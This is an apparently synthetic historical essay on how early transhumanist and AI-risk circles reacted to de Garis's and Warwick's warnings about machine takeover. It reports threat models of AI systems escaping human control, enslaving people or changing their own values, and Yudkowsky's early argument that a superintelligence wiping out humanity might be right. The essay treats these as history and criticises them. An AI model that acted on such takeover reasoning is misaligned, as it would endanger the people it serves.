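# Why the early AI-risk community sidelined Hugo de Garis's artilect warning and Kevin Warwick's cyborg warning

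## The two warnings and the people who heard them

Hugo de Garis and Kevin Warwick are academic engineers who warned the public in the 1990s that intelligent machines could displace or destroy humanity. De Garis worked on what he called artificial brains, first in Japan and later on three continents. Warwick built robots in England and had a silicon chip implanted in his arm. In the same decade, a loose circle of futurists, many of whom knew each other through a handful of mailing lists, began the discussion that grew into the study of AI risk. Its members knew about de Garis by the summer of 1997 at the latest, but they built little on what he or Warwick said.

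The idea that machines might overtake people was older than either man's warning. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) traces it through the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "intelligence explosion" in which clever machines design cleverer ones, and the novelist Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Unlike Good and Vinge, de Garis and Warwick claimed to be building early versions of what they feared.

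### De Garis and the artilect war

De Garis was born in Sydney in 1947 and took degrees in applied mathematics and theoretical physics. He left Australia in his early twenties and worked in the computer industry for years before starting a doctorate in artificial intelligence in Brussels at about forty. This account is his own, from *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), which includes a chapter on who he is and whether readers should believe him. In 1992 he moved to Japan as a postdoctoral researcher, and that summer an acquaintance in Virginia told him about chips that a string of bits can rewire. He realized that he might be able to evolve such strings by keeping and mutating the better ones, and he has called himself the father of the field that resulted, evolvable hardware. From 1993 he worked at a laboratory in Kyoto on an artificial brain, which he announced would have a billion artificial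 neurons by 2001. At the end of 1999 he left for a laboratory in Brussels, where the city's government granted him a million dollars, and by 2001 he headed a group at Utah State University. He later moved to Xiamen University in China to direct a "China-Brain Project" with a budget of 3 million RMB over four years.

De Garis gave his warning before nearly all of this work. In *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), an article for *AI Magazine*, he predicted that the main political question of the next century would be who or what is to be the dominant species on the planet, and he asked for a world conference on the matter. The same spring he wrote *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), an essay published in a philosophy journal, which explained the word he had coined. An artilect, short for "artificial intellect", is a machine vastly more intelligent than any human. De Garis worried about artilects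 that could redesign themselves. He reasoned that such a machine would have to experiment on itself, and that some experiment might alter its "moral circuits" so that it no longer cared about people. The essay also includes the two human factions of his later story, though he then called one of them the "Terras".

By 2001 de Garis's story had settled into a conflict between two groups. Cosmists want to build artilects. They see this as humanity's destiny and almost as a religion, and they accept the chance that the artilects will wipe humanity out. Terrans want artilects never to exist. As de Garis presents their case, no one could know in advance whether artilects would respect the species that made them or come to see people roughly as people see mosquitoes, so the only way to eliminate the risk is not to build them. When the Terrans see that the Cosmists are close to succeeding, they will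 therefore try to kill them, judging a few million deaths acceptable if billions of people survive.

De Garis predicted a war between people over whether to build machines that he thought might exterminate humanity. He expected it in the second half of the twenty-first century, with billions of deaths, and coined the word "gigadeath" for killing on that scale. He wrote that he had looked for a way to avoid the war and found none.

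De Garis was openly divided. "So publicly I'm Terran," he wrote, and two sentences later, "Privately I'm Cosmist." He kept building because he found the prospect of godlike machines magnificent, and he raised the alarm because he thought the public should have the chance to stop people like him. He saw no hurry to stop, since he expected near-human intelligence to take decades and useful household robots to come first. Readers in 2001 therefore saw a man calling for a debate on whether to halt research that he was pursuing himself and hoped at least part of humanity would complete.

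### Warwick and the march of the machines

Warwick grew up in Coventry, left school at sixteen to become an apprentice at British Telecom, and studied for his A levels during coffee breaks and lunch hours. He took a degree at Aston and a doctorate at Imperial College London, then worked at Newcastle, Oxford and the University of Warwick. These details come from a newspaper profile, *The latest in silicon implants* (Swain, 1998). In 1988 he became a professor in the cybernetics department at the University of Reading. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In August 1998 he carried a chip in his arm for nine days. It let a computer track him around the department, open his laboratory door and switch on the lights, as he explained in *Cyborg 1.0*, an article in *Wired*.

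Warwick's warning reached the public on 6 March 1997, when the London publisher Century brought out *March of the Machines*. The next day he set out the argument in a newspaper article, *Come in humans, your time is up* (Warwick, 1997). He argued that humans dominate the earth because they are more intelligent than anything else on it, not because they are strong or fast, and that machines are gaining intelligence. Machines need not be conscious or think as people do to surpass them, and he expected them to do so because of their differences from us. A network that only made decisions could do no more than run the banks and the stock exchange. A network in charge of missiles or pilotless aircraft could act on the world, and might decide to fire before an enemy's network did. A country that switched off its network in wartime would be open to attack, he argued, and society already depended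 too heavily on the Internet to switch that off either.

Warwick described a future in which people would live as slaves, on human farms or perhaps as pets. In the book, in a passage that Swain quotes, he wrote that humans "will be as outmoded as the dinosaurs". He also thought this would happen soon. According to the publisher's description of *March of the Machines*, he already had robots with the brain power of a wasp, robots with that of a cat would soon follow, and machines as intelligent as humans would exist within ten years. According to the same description, he urged an anti-proliferation treaty. This was at least the outline of a political remedy, but people who remember Warwick for his implants seldom mention it.

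Warwick became known for a different answer, the cyborg upgrade, which would join the human nervous system to the machine so that the superior intelligence was partly one's own. In *I, Cyborg*, his account of the implants, he still expects machines far more intelligent than humans to make the important decisions eventually, and asks whether people can escape obsolescence by upgrading themselves. At a debate in Edinburgh, reported in Times Higher Education's *Slaves of the machines*, listeners accepted the case for implants, which could help paralysed patients, but Warwick had more trouble persuading people that it was sane to expect computers to take over the world.

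De Garis thought the upgrade useless. He called it naive because it could keep the peace only if all of humanity converted at the same rate, and he expected the Terrans to hate a person with an artilect's brain as much as they hated an artilect. In a short 2008 conference paper, also called *The Artilect War*, he made the Cyborgs a third party in the conflict and had the Terrans attack them along with the Cosmists. So a listener could not accept or reject the two warnings as a single position. Warwick feared loss of control to machines within a decade or two, while de Garis feared a human war several decades later, in which Warwick's remedy would only give the Terrans more people to attack.

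### The listeners

From about 1996 to 2014, the early AI-risk community consisted of the Extropians, the SL4 mailing list, the Singularity Institute and the circle around the philosopher Nick Bostrom. This report explains why the community responded as it did to the two warnings.

The Extropians came first. They were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the present limits of the human body and mind. Max More and Tom Morrow started a magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992, but Bostrom judges that the mailing list, which opened in 1991, mattered most. The movement's principles included "boundless expansion" and "dynamic optimism", and it had a strong libertarian flavour at first. Bostrom recalls that the quality of posts on transhumanist lists was varied, "putting it mildly", but that the best were well ahead of anything in print. *An interactive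 version of the extropians mailing list*, a searchable archive, holds about 256,000 messages from twenty years. One reader, who described the old forum in *a double feature on the extropians* (2023), kept finding that members had covered much of the modern argument about AI and existential risk by 1996.

Bostrom joined the list in 1995, as a graduate student from Sweden. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American with no formal education beyond school, was posting there in the same years. In November 1996, aged seventeen, he wrote the essay "Staring into the Singularity". The Singularity is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence is expected to make the future impossible to extrapolate. More later named both men as participants in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter. Other regulars in the mid-1990s were Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden, the economist Robin Hanson,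 and the programmer Hal Finney.

In early 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. They wanted a version of transhumanism that universities could respect, without the cultishness that critics had attributed to some earlier gatherings. This gave them a reason to be careful about whom they associated with, but it does not show that they deliberately avoided de Garis or Warwick.

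The first message on Yudkowsky's SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", went out on 6 February 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. On 27 July he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. Its declared purpose was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed to have benevolent goals and to keep them. In de Garis's vocabulary, the early risk community's first organisation devoted entirely to AI began as a Cosmist one, though it meant to make the artilect safe.

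The last of the group was the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom opened at Oxford in 2005 with money from the entrepreneur James Martin. Sandberg joined in January 2006. Ough points out in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Sandberg and Bostrom were both Extropians. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls that the institute's early work dealt largely with the ethics of human enhancement. Members talked about the danger from AI for years, but it became a core part of their academic research only around 2010, when the AI chapter of a book Bostrom was writing outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). For much of the period, therefore, Oxford produced little academic work on AI risk that could have cited de Garis or Warwick.

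The same few names keep turning up:

| | Extropians list | World Transhumanist Association | SL4 and Singularity Institute | Future of Humanity Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | from 1995 | co-founder, 1998 | later an adviser | founder, 2005 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | from the mid-1990s | | founder of SL4 and co-founder of the institute, 2000 | speaker at its 2008 conference |
| Anders Sandberg | regular by the mid-1990s | contributor to its founding FAQ | | researcher from 2006 |
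| Robin Hanson | regular by the mid-1990s | | | research associate |
| Hal Finney | regular by the mid-1990s | | | |

This overlap affects how much the neglect can prove, because four organisations with so many shared members may have made something closer to one judgement than four. That judgement may have formed on the Extropians list in the late 1990s and carried over from there. But membership of a list, especially one that large, is no evidence that a person read any given message on it.

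### What counts as sidelining

"Sidelined" is vague enough to fit almost any record, so here it means that members of the early risk community knew of a warning and discussed it, but did not argue with it at length, cite it in their published work for the warning it contained, or build on it. Evidence could show that any of these conditions was not met. A long essay by a member criticizing the reasoning of Cosmists and Terrans would count as argument, but a joke or a two-paragraph summary would not. Citing de Garis for his evolved circuits would not count as citing his warning. Building on the warning would mean working on the problem he raised, for instance by asking how a society might decide whether to build artilects without fighting over it.

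De Garis's warning was known, even though it was sidelined. On 28 August 1997 Finney, in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, told the Extropians about an interview de Garis had given to *Wired*, explained the two camps, and compared the forecast with the roboticist Hans Moravec's. By March 1999 anyone could also read the 1990 essay on de Garis's laboratory web page.

Sidelining a claim is also different from refuting it. A claim is refuted when someone identifies the mistake in it and others drop it for that reason. People often drop a claim without any such refutation. De Garis spent a year or more trying to interest the Princeton ethicist Peter Singer, who was not part of the AI-risk community, in writing a book on artilect ethics. Singer replied that he was unsure where to place de Garis between "total flake" and "genius ahead of his time". He did not write the book, though his reply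 raised no objection to the argument.

The community may have sidelined the two warnings in this sense without anyone deciding to. Most ideas that people post to a busy mailing list are forgotten, so the neglect of these two needs a special explanation only if comparable warnings got more attention.

De Garis's 2009 debate with J. Storrs Hall is a borderline case under this definition. Hall was president of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation with close ties to the transhumanists. They debated at the second conference on artificial general intelligence, the attempt to build machines with broad, human-like ability. Hall argued that rising machine intelligence would bring a utopia, and de Garis argued that it would bring the war. IEET, a think tank from the same milieu, posted films of both talks on its site with its *Debate on AGI*. So twelve years after Finney's post, de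 Garis got a public hearing from people very close to the early risk community. He was therefore not ignored, and "sidelined" would also be the wrong word if members of the community had later taken up the argument in their own work.

There are several possible explanations for why the early AI-risk community sidelined de Garis and Warwick. One is that they looked like publicity-seekers, so serious people kept their distance. Another is that they were fatalists who offered no remedy anyone could work on. A third is that they warned of a struggle over machines, or against them, and left out the question of what goals a machine is given. A fourth is that the brain machines and the implants did not deliver what their makers had promised. The last is that many of their listeners wanted superintelligence soon.

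## What members of the mailing lists wrote at the time, 1997 to 2002

The Extropians heard about de Garis's machine before they heard about his warning. In the earliest known mention, *de Garis brain project*, the Australian novelist Damien Broderick (1996) copied out de Garis's announcement of the billion-neuron brain and a forecast that brain-like computers would be a trillion-dollar industry in twenty years. The post does not mention a war. More engineering news followed in 1997, including *FYI:GANN*, which carried an appeal from de Garis for faster ways to evolve circuits, and an update called *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains*.

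De Garis's warning reached the list in August 1997, when Finney summarized the *Wired* interview. In that version, the Cosmists flee into space to build their artilects, the Terrans chase them to destroy the work, and the Cosmists have to arm themselves quickly. Finney noted that Moravec, who also expected AIs in space, thought they would leave the Earth alone for some time. Finney did not say which forecast he believed. He ended the post by remarking dryly that de Garis had some way to go before his machines took over.

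### Which team to join

In *Artilects & stuff*, den Otter (1999) quoted de Garis's prediction that a war killing billions was "almost inevitable" before the end of the century, and mentioned a place where readers could join a Cosmist or a Terran team. Den Otter agreed with the forecast, adding a winking smiley, and guessed that this meant being a Terran, "though it sounds a bit Luddite".

Another member, Spike Jones, asked which team to join if one believed that artilects were extremely dangerous but could not be stopped indefinitely, and that responsible and ethical people therefore had to develop them carefully. This position fit neither of de Garis's teams, and it is roughly the one the Singularity Institute adopted the following year. James Veverka (1999) answered by recommending a series of novels by Gregory Benford about people fighting machines.

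Yudkowsky (1999) suggested the "Grown-Ups Team", for people who thought AIs more dangerous than all hell but still less dangerous than humans. He added that de Garis was living in a fantasyland because he seemed to expect the Cosmists and Terrans to settle things in a planetary debating match, when war or political power would decide the matter. This is the earliest known criticism of de Garis by the future founder of the Singularity Institute, and it misrepresented his view. De Garis did call for a public debate, but he expected a war, and den Otter had quoted him saying so in the post that opened the thread. The reply does show that Yudkowsky did not object to calling AI dangerous.

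In January 2000 members of the list returned to the subject of de Garis's hardware. Yudkowsky, replying to a post about the artificial neurons, argued that a brain starts from a fairly ordered state and that a great deal of richness has to enter it as it grows. He wrote that unless de Garis had planned for as much richness to enter his network, he would end up with a very large earthworm. Yudkowsky had also come to think that software would determine when the Singularity came, which made a record number of neurons less interesting. The writer of another post in the discussion doubted that de Garis could run a trillion neurons in real time by 2011, and complained that de Garis's website treated memory as the main constraint and left out running speed.

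Not everyone shared these objections to the machine. In October 2000 a member who posted as Spudboy100 wrote that if de Garis was not working on military AI, the best people were not working on it. In reply, J. R. Molloy (2000) looked forward to the time "when we become Artilects", applying to future humans the word de Garis used for machines that might exterminate humanity.

A longer exchange about the danger itself began on 13 May 2000, when Terry Colvin (2000) forwarded an article from *The Age*, a Melbourne newspaper. The reporter wrote that de Garis feared his experiments might lead to the extermination of the human race. According to the article, a first brain of 75 million neurons would go into a robot cat in 2001, and a third-generation machine with a trillion neurons would follow in about 2011. De Garis expected that by then people would be debating whether to go further.

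E. Shaun Russell (2000), who had met de Garis at a party some years earlier, doubted that de Garis was afraid, and asked whether someone who truly feared extermination would be planning superior AI. Russell also thought that such articles discussed AI in isolation, when nanotechnology, genetic engineering and space travel were advancing too. Still, he doubted that people could keep up with AI, and thought that most of humanity should leave the planet by about 2070.

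Robert Bradbury (2000) did not accept the inference about sincerity. He pointed out that nearly all microbiologists and genetic engineers know the harm their work could do, and they carry on. This is a good answer, and it fits what de Garis wrote about his own divided loyalties. Bradbury also questioned the danger. He argued that superior AI could exterminate people only if it had enough control over the physical world, or if people gave up and drowned themselves like lemmings. Most people, he added, already deal with others more intelligent than themselves and survive. That comparison is weak, because the smartest person's lead over the rest of us is tiny compared with an artilect's, but it was fair to ask how an AI would exterminate people.

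Spudboy100 (2000) doubted that anyone would develop a marauding AI within about seventy years and proposed doubling that time. A member called xllb (2000), who admitted to knowing little about the subject, observed that children usually look after their parents even though they end up with more power, and asked whether someone could work out why and build a reason for loyalty into the machines. Nobody else who wrote about de Garis in these threads came so close to the problem of goal specification, which is how to give a machine aims whose pursuit is good for people.

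### The Discovery Channel film

On 22 June 2000, in a post titled *Hugo de Garis*, Bryan Moss (2000) told the list that he had been flicking through satellite channels at two in the morning when he found a film featuring de Garis. It showed an atomic bomb, human skulls, a ruined world, and de Garis looking serious beside his brain machine. "Cue sensationalism," Moss wrote. He also pasted in a notice from de Garis's website, in which de Garis hoped the film would reach several hundred million people and wondered whether they would find its message too fantastical. Moss ended by joking that it was all the fault of Bill Joy, the computer scientist who had called that year for relinquishment, the choice not to develop dangerous technologies.

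Yudkowsky (2000) replied nineteen minutes later. He wrote that de Garis had been doing this long before Joy, but that both made portentous statements while giving the impression that it was all a game, as though they enjoyed television cameras and "acting concerned". He saw no sign that either man cared about preventing the holocausts he predicted. He found their forecasts and remedies so unrealistic that they seemed chosen for dramatic effect, and wrote: "Relinquishment? Cosmists versus Terrans? What planet did these guys grow up on?"

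Yudkowsky suspected the men of performing partly because he thought their forecasts and remedies were so bad. If he inferred the motive from the ideas, it cannot by itself explain why he rejected them, even though this post is the strongest evidence for the view that the early risk community dismissed de Garis as a publicity-seeker. Nor did he give a reason why people would not split into camps over AI. He found the two warring camps ridiculous nine months after faulting de Garis for leaving out war.

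Sandberg was kinder to de Garis. In a passage that Brian Atkins (2000) quoted two days later, Sandberg agreed that de Garis was exaggerating and thought de Garis might be making the conflict more likely by setting it up in advance "in a very cartoonish manner". But he credited de Garis with trying to think ahead about the drastic philosophical and ideological consequences of AI, and wished for a reasoned debate.

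Atkins asked how anyone could debate something whose outcome nobody could know. The first AI, he wrote, might kill everyone or upload everyone. In his view, that left a few questions to discuss: how much of the risk people could manage, what chance of extinction would remain, how this compared with the risk of not developing AI, and who should build the first one. His list reads like an outline of the later work of the Singularity Institute, which he and Yudkowsky founded the next month. It does not include the fight among humans that de Garis expected, though Atkins did not argue that such a fight was unlikely.

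Moss wrote again that day, saying that Sandberg had given de Garis too much credit, since a vision of gigadeath did nothing to address the philosophical questions. Moss divided the supposed threat into two parts. The first was that the intelligence is artificial, and Moss considered it needless discrimination to hold that against it. The second was that it might be far more capable than people, and Moss was disturbed by the idea of classing a more capable mind with nuclear weapons. Moss asked at what point it becomes legitimate to feel threatened by someone else's capabilities. This is a real objection to de Garis, but it would count just as much against Atkins and Yudkowsky, who also thought that a more capable intelligence might kill everyone.

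The film was still being shown in a shortened version. In January 2001 a member named Denis Bider asked who the researcher in it was, and Sandberg (2001) replied with the fullest known assessment of de Garis by a central member in these years. He called de Garis's research very nice and his dire warnings irritating. He accepted much of what de Garis believed, including that successful AI had explosive potential and that there would be strong tensions between different views of how humans and machines should develop. But he complained that de Garis did nothing for reasoned debate and promoted "a simplistic YES!/NEVER! shouting match", which might help to bring about the conflict de Garis predicted. Sandberg thought this was bad academic style but a great way to get into the media.

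Sandberg also partly blamed AI researchers in general, saying most knew too little about economics, social systems and philosophy. His example was Moravec, whose idea of taxing AI companies to keep humans wealthy had made an economist Sandberg knew laugh. So Sandberg called de Garis simplistic by a standard that Moravec, one of the list's favourite authors, also failed.

By August 2002 list members hardly discussed the artilect war. Broderick (2002), in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, asked "Is he a dud?" and answered that de Garis was now an associate professor in Utah. Most of the post is de Garis's own account of how the brain project ended when his Brussels laboratory went bankrupt. Colin Hales (2002) replied that he had exchanged a few emails with de Garis, mostly about the safety and ethics of AI. He suspected that de Garis was treating evolution as a silver bullet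 and missing something about the structure of brains, but thought him worth watching. Hales's private list of eight "mindsmiths" included both de Garis and Yudkowsky.

### Warwick as hero and as threat

Warwick got a warmer welcome at first, at least from Yudkowsky. On 20 October 1999 James Ganong sent the list a link to an article in Salon (1999) about Warwick's plan to wire himself to a computer. The article also covered his warning. Warwick thought the ability to become cyborgs might save the human race if the worst happened.

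Yudkowsky (1999) reposted a comment he had left on the magazine's forum. He strongly approved of Warwick's "high-tech playfulness" and thought it the right attitude for facing a future of nanotechnological weapons and artificial intelligence. He said fear would not help. Yudkowsky, who was then optimistic about AI, wrote that he would not fear the outcome if all of humanity could meet the creation of transhuman intelligence with Warwick's enthusiasm, but he did not mention that Warwick himself feared it.

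The next morning, Jim Fehlinger (1999) brought Warwick's warning to the list in its most lurid form. He quoted at length from a chapter of Warwick's 1998 book *In the Mind of the Machine* that describes the year 2050. Machines keep human labourers in camps after castrating them and trimming their brains to remove anger, depression and abstract thought. The labourers start work at age 12 and work almost 16 hours a day. Most are worn out at 27 or 28, and the machines burn them.

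Finney had reported de Garis's forecast without taking sides, but was angry this time. Finney (1999) wrote that a scenario like this was possible but that it "smacks of racism". Finney argued that people had been the villains in all the historical cases of camps and forced labour, and that nothing about machines as such made them more inclined to villainy. Machines might as easily be the victims, as intelligent slaves whose owners destroy them once they are no longer useful. Finney invited readers to replace "machines" with the name of any ethnic group and see how irresponsible the passage became.

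Finney's response deals well with the story but poorly with the argument behind it. Warwick's argument depended on machines being more intelligent than people and did not require them to be hostile, since people dominate cattle without hating them. Finney did not consider that a machine could harm people without malice.

That evening, John Grigg (1999) relayed a better-developed reply from Thomas Donaldson, a writer on cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later). Donaldson had reviewed the same book for the magazine *Cryonics* and found its main claim "almost laughable". In Grigg's summary, Donaldson argued that the brightest people seldom run businesses or governments, and that educated Greek slaves served Roman masters without rebelling. People could program computers to be more obedient than any slave and to ask for instructions about anything outside their remit. He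 also argued that a machine would have to want to take over before it did so, and that desire does not come automatically with intelligence. He expected people to find ways to merge with computers, though in Warwick's book the takeover comes before that can happen.

The point about desire is the strongest argument against either man in any of these threads. It separates a machine's intelligence from its desires, so what matters is which goals programmers choose. Donaldson used it to reassure people, assuming that programmers could give machines the right desires. Grigg found the review convincing but still wondered whether an AI might become malevolent in a way nobody had foreseen. He also mentioned that the list had discussed obedient machines many times before. Members who cared about the danger of AI therefore had other places to argue about it and did not need Warwick or de Garis to raise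 it.

A year later, members discussed only the implant. In December 2000 CNN reported that Warwick would have a chip connected to the nerves of his arm, and speculated about whether his brain would "freak out". Finney (2000) expected a tingling sensation at most and called the excitement magical thinking. A member called mez (2000) found the experiment unremarkable compared with brain implants that restored some vision to blind people or let paralysed people move a cursor. Russell (2000), by then operations officer of the Extropy Institute, called Warwick a "media darling" and an amateur who might, in the long run, do as much damage to the public view of futurist technology as the Luddites.

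Russell's worry about the public came up again the following spring. On 6 May, in *Professor set to 'control' wife by cyborg implant*, Molloy (2001) passed on a *Sunday Times* report that surgeons would put chips into both Warwick and his wife, and called it a load of hype. J Corbally, a member who had read *In the Mind of the Machine*, replied that Warwick did not think humans would survive AI, and did not believe in uploading or machine-enhanced humans either. Molloy answered on 7 May, quoting Warwick's prediction of human slavery and hoping that the implants would soften his views.

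Sandberg's response was the most hostile thing he is known to have written about either man. In a post that Max More (2001) quoted, Sandberg called Warwick's speculations, combined with Warwick's skill with the media, "a quite worrying threat to transhumanism". He argued that Warwick's spectacular stunts would draw attention to his ideas about a coming catastrophe and spread hostility to AI, and that de Garis was "doing nearly the same thing". In Sandberg's view, Warwick had not thought much about how AI was likely to develop or how people and AI would interact. Sandberg therefore said that the Extropy Institute's next conference, Extro-5, needed to start a more serious debate about "how to make AI social".

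More, who was president of the Extropy Institute and chair of the conference, agreed completely. He wanted to follow the conference with a public statement offering a range of alternatives to human annihilation, which Warwick, de Garis and others were presenting as the only possible future. Warwick and de Garis had become a public relations problem, and More proposed to answer them in the press.

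This exchange makes it hard to attribute the hostility to a simple dislike of showmanship. Warwick was already a showman in October 1999, when Yudkowsky praised him for having fun with implants. Sandberg and More were alarmed by showmanship that promoted a frightening message. They may have objected because they wanted AI built, or because they thought the message was false and likely to do harm. The posts fit both readings, and they may not have separated the two reasons themselves.

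More also wrote that he had seen no hint of alternative possibilities from Warwick. Two days later, in the same thread, Molloy posted a bookseller's synopsis of *In the Mind of the Machine* that did include a remedy, the proposed anti-proliferation treaty. Molloy thought it sounded like a prelude to enforced relinquishment, and said that Warwick had to prove intelligent robots possible before the urgency became "less laughable". Molloy's mocking comments are the only known response to the proposal on the list.

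The rest of the thread treated Warwick as a bad artist. Natasha Vita-More (2001), an artist and prominent transhumanist, called his work performance art done for sensationalism, though she admitted she was not very familiar with him. Sandberg replied that Warwick's performances, with their slapstick and gadgets, did not fit his Terminator-like opinions. Vita-More then called the work a misuse of machinery for shock. But in August 2003, a little after the period covered here, Brett Paatsch (2003) defended Warwick's experiments and recommended his handling of the media as an example to ambitious Extropians.

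### The objections counted

Thirteen people objected to de Garis or Warwick. The table counts each person once for each kind of objection to each man, however often they repeated it.

| Objection | To de Garis | To Warwick |
|---|---|---|
| He seeks attention, or does not mean it | 4: Russell, Moss, Yudkowsky, Sandberg | 4: Russell, Molloy, Sandberg, Vita-More |
| The warning damages debate or turns people against the technology | 3: Moss, Sandberg, More | 4: Finney, Russell, Sandberg, More |
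| The forecast or remedy is unrealistic or badly thought out | 4: Yudkowsky, Russell, Spudboy100, Sandberg | 2: Sandberg, Molloy |
| Intelligent machines need not be a threat | 2: Moss, Bradbury | 2: Finney, Grigg (for Donaldson) |
| The engineering is weaker than it sounds | 2: Yudkowsky, Hales | 2: Finney, mez |

Of the 29 objections, 15 concern how the two men spoke or affected other people, and only four address whether intelligent machines are dangerous. Some of the sorting is a matter of judgement. For example, Molloy's "hype" could refer to the newspaper as easily as to Warwick. The table omits the January 2000 post about running speed because its authorship is uncertain. Moving one or two entries would not change the general pattern.

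No one who criticized de Garis complained that he had neglected the question of what goals to give a machine, although a reader who knows the later literature would expect that objection. Donaldson's review and Sandberg's remark about making AI social come near it, but both were about Warwick. Only Yudkowsky, More and Molloy complained about the lack of a workable remedy, and they did so briefly. Members also considered human extinction a suitable topic. In the same spring as the thread about Warwick and his wife, Bostrom posted the abstract of *Existential Risks*, a paper on threats to the survival of intelligent life.

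Thirteen people are a tiny part of the list. The *Extropians* index for August 2000 alone has 1,633 messages, and none of their subject lines names de Garis or Warwick. Of the thirteen, only Yudkowsky, Sandberg, Finney and More are major figures in the community's history, and neither Bostrom nor Hanson wrote any of the posts described here about the two men. Other members may well have replied in the same threads. The list's first years are lost, and a member told a horrified Yudkowsky in June 1999 that nobody had archived them. De Garis published his first warnings in 1989 and 1990, so any reaction to them on the list before about 1996 has probably disappeared.

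The count includes no posts from SL4. Two searches for de Garis's name found none on that list, but they did not cover its whole archive, and no comparable search has been made for Warwick, so the count doesn't show what SL4's members thought. They may have had more to say than the Extropians did, because in April 2001 a member called Arctic Fox (2001) was directing people to SL4 for discussions of the public reaction to the Singularity and of how the Singularity Institute should handle the media.

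People also wrote these posts quickly, for an audience of friends. Yudkowsky wrote his harshest one in nineteen minutes, and his earlier reply got de Garis's forecast backwards. Vita-More judged a man she said she hardly knew. Such posts are good evidence of members' first reactions and of what they thought they could say without being challenged, but much weaker evidence of what they would have concluded after working through the argument in *The Artilect War* or *March of the Machines*.

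## What members later said about their own views

Some of the people who mocked de Garis and Warwick on the Extropians list were looking forward to the superintelligence the two men feared. The warnings may have been sidelined because many listeners wanted superintelligence soon and did not yet see it as the main danger. The best evidence for this is Yudkowsky's later, lengthy account of how wrong he had been.

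Yudkowsky described his earlier views in a series of autobiographical posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. According to the listing at GreaterWrong (2008), the early posts appeared from 15 September 2008, and the most important, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, followed on 30 September. He wrote them to teach readers how to reason, using his younger self as the bad example, so he had a motive to make his old mistakes look stark. He also admitted in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he was unsure what order things had happened in, "let alone what year", that he could not stand to read his old writing, and that people who were there had already corrected him once. His posts from 1998 and 1999 are therefore a useful check on his later account, and they support it on most points, but not all.

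### Why a superintelligence would do the right thing

Yudkowsky recalled in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* that from 1996 to 2000 he wanted any superintelligence at all, as fast as possible. He would have accepted ad hoc rules, open-source code or evolutionary programming, preferably all of them at once in a Manhattan Project. Evolution was also de Garis's method. So when Yudkowsky made fun of de Garis's artificial neurons in January 2000, his complaint was that they would fail to produce intelligence, rather than that they might succeed.

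He had an argument for hurrying, which he reconstructed in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. He did not know whether life had any meaning. Call the probability that it does *p*, and let *U(a)* be the value of an action *a* if it does. If life has no meaning, he supposed, every outcome is worth zero. The expected value of the action is then

*p* × *U(a)* + (1 − *p*) × 0.

According to this argument, every action has the same value if life has no meaning, so that possibility cannot affect the choice, and one should act as though life has a meaning. People still disagreed about what that meaning was, so they needed a superintelligence to find out. If anyone objected that the machine would wipe out humanity, the reply was that either this was the right thing to do, or nothing was right, and then building the machine could not be wrong.

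The argument works only if the machine acts on what it discovers. Yudkowsky took this for granted because he thought "should" would compel any mind that worked it out. The argument also requires the second term to be the same for every action. The term would differ between actions if people would rather stay alive even in a universe without meaning, because they would consider an action that kills them worse than one that does not.

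Yudkowsky also concluded that if a superintelligence would do whatever was right, nobody had a good reason to fight over who built it or whether to build it. He recalled in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that he found the idea of such a fight "unbearably stupid". De Garis was predicting that fight, and in June 2000 Yudkowsky asked what planet de Garis had grown up on. The 2008 posts do not mention de Garis, so the connection is an inference, but Yudkowsky was expressing similar views at the time. When den Otter suggested in March 1999 escaping to Mars before the trouble started, Yudkowsky replied that there was effectively no chance of some humans transcending while others died, and that "There are no differential choices between humans." Someone who believes this will see nothing for Cosmists and Terrans to fight about, although people can still go to war without a good reason.

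Yudkowsky also made the argument about morality in his 1998 posts. On 6 December he told Bostrom that if something was truly and objectively moral, entities existing after the Singularity would be bound by the same reasoning. If they were not bound by morality, he added, "we have a REAL problem" (Yudkowsky 1998).

Yudkowsky's memory is less reliable on how safe he thought AI was. In 2008 he wrote that he had assumed any movement toward superintelligence was "a pure good without a hint of danger". But on 7 December 1998 he called the Singularity a gigantic tidal wave that "does not turn to our wishes" (Yudkowsky 1998). In November 1999 he wrote that all of humanity would share one fate when the superintelligences arrived, and that he did not know what it was. That year he also proposed his "Grown-Ups Team" for people who thought AI extremely dangerous. So he knew that a superintelligence might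 kill everyone. He seems to have thought that if it did, it would have a good reason.

### The fear of nanotechnology

Yudkowsky expected humanity to die soon if nobody built a superintelligence, so "optimism" is a misleading name for this outlook. He wrote in *Raised in Technophilia* that he first doubted his childhood faith in technology in 1997 or 1998, during a debate about molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of machines atom by atom. Others argued that defending against nanotechnological weapons would be easy. Yudkowsky thought that attackers had had the advantage since 1945 and would keep it, and he realized that intelligent life on Earth might not survive. He decided that AI had to come before nanotechnology, which was already his plan.

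The record from 1998 and 1999 supports this part of the recollection. When a list member asked in December 1998 why anyone should build a self-improving AI, Yudkowsky (1998) answered, "Primarily to beat the nanotechnologists." In a March 1999 passage that den Otter quoted, Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to take off, and he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015.

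Given those numbers, slowing AI down made extinction more likely, so a Terran victory would have been a disaster, and so would Warwick's anti-proliferation treaty if it worked. The nanotechnology war never came, and Yudkowsky had little basis for his dates. But he rejected calls to stop because he thought delay increased the risk of extinction, not because he took that risk lightly.

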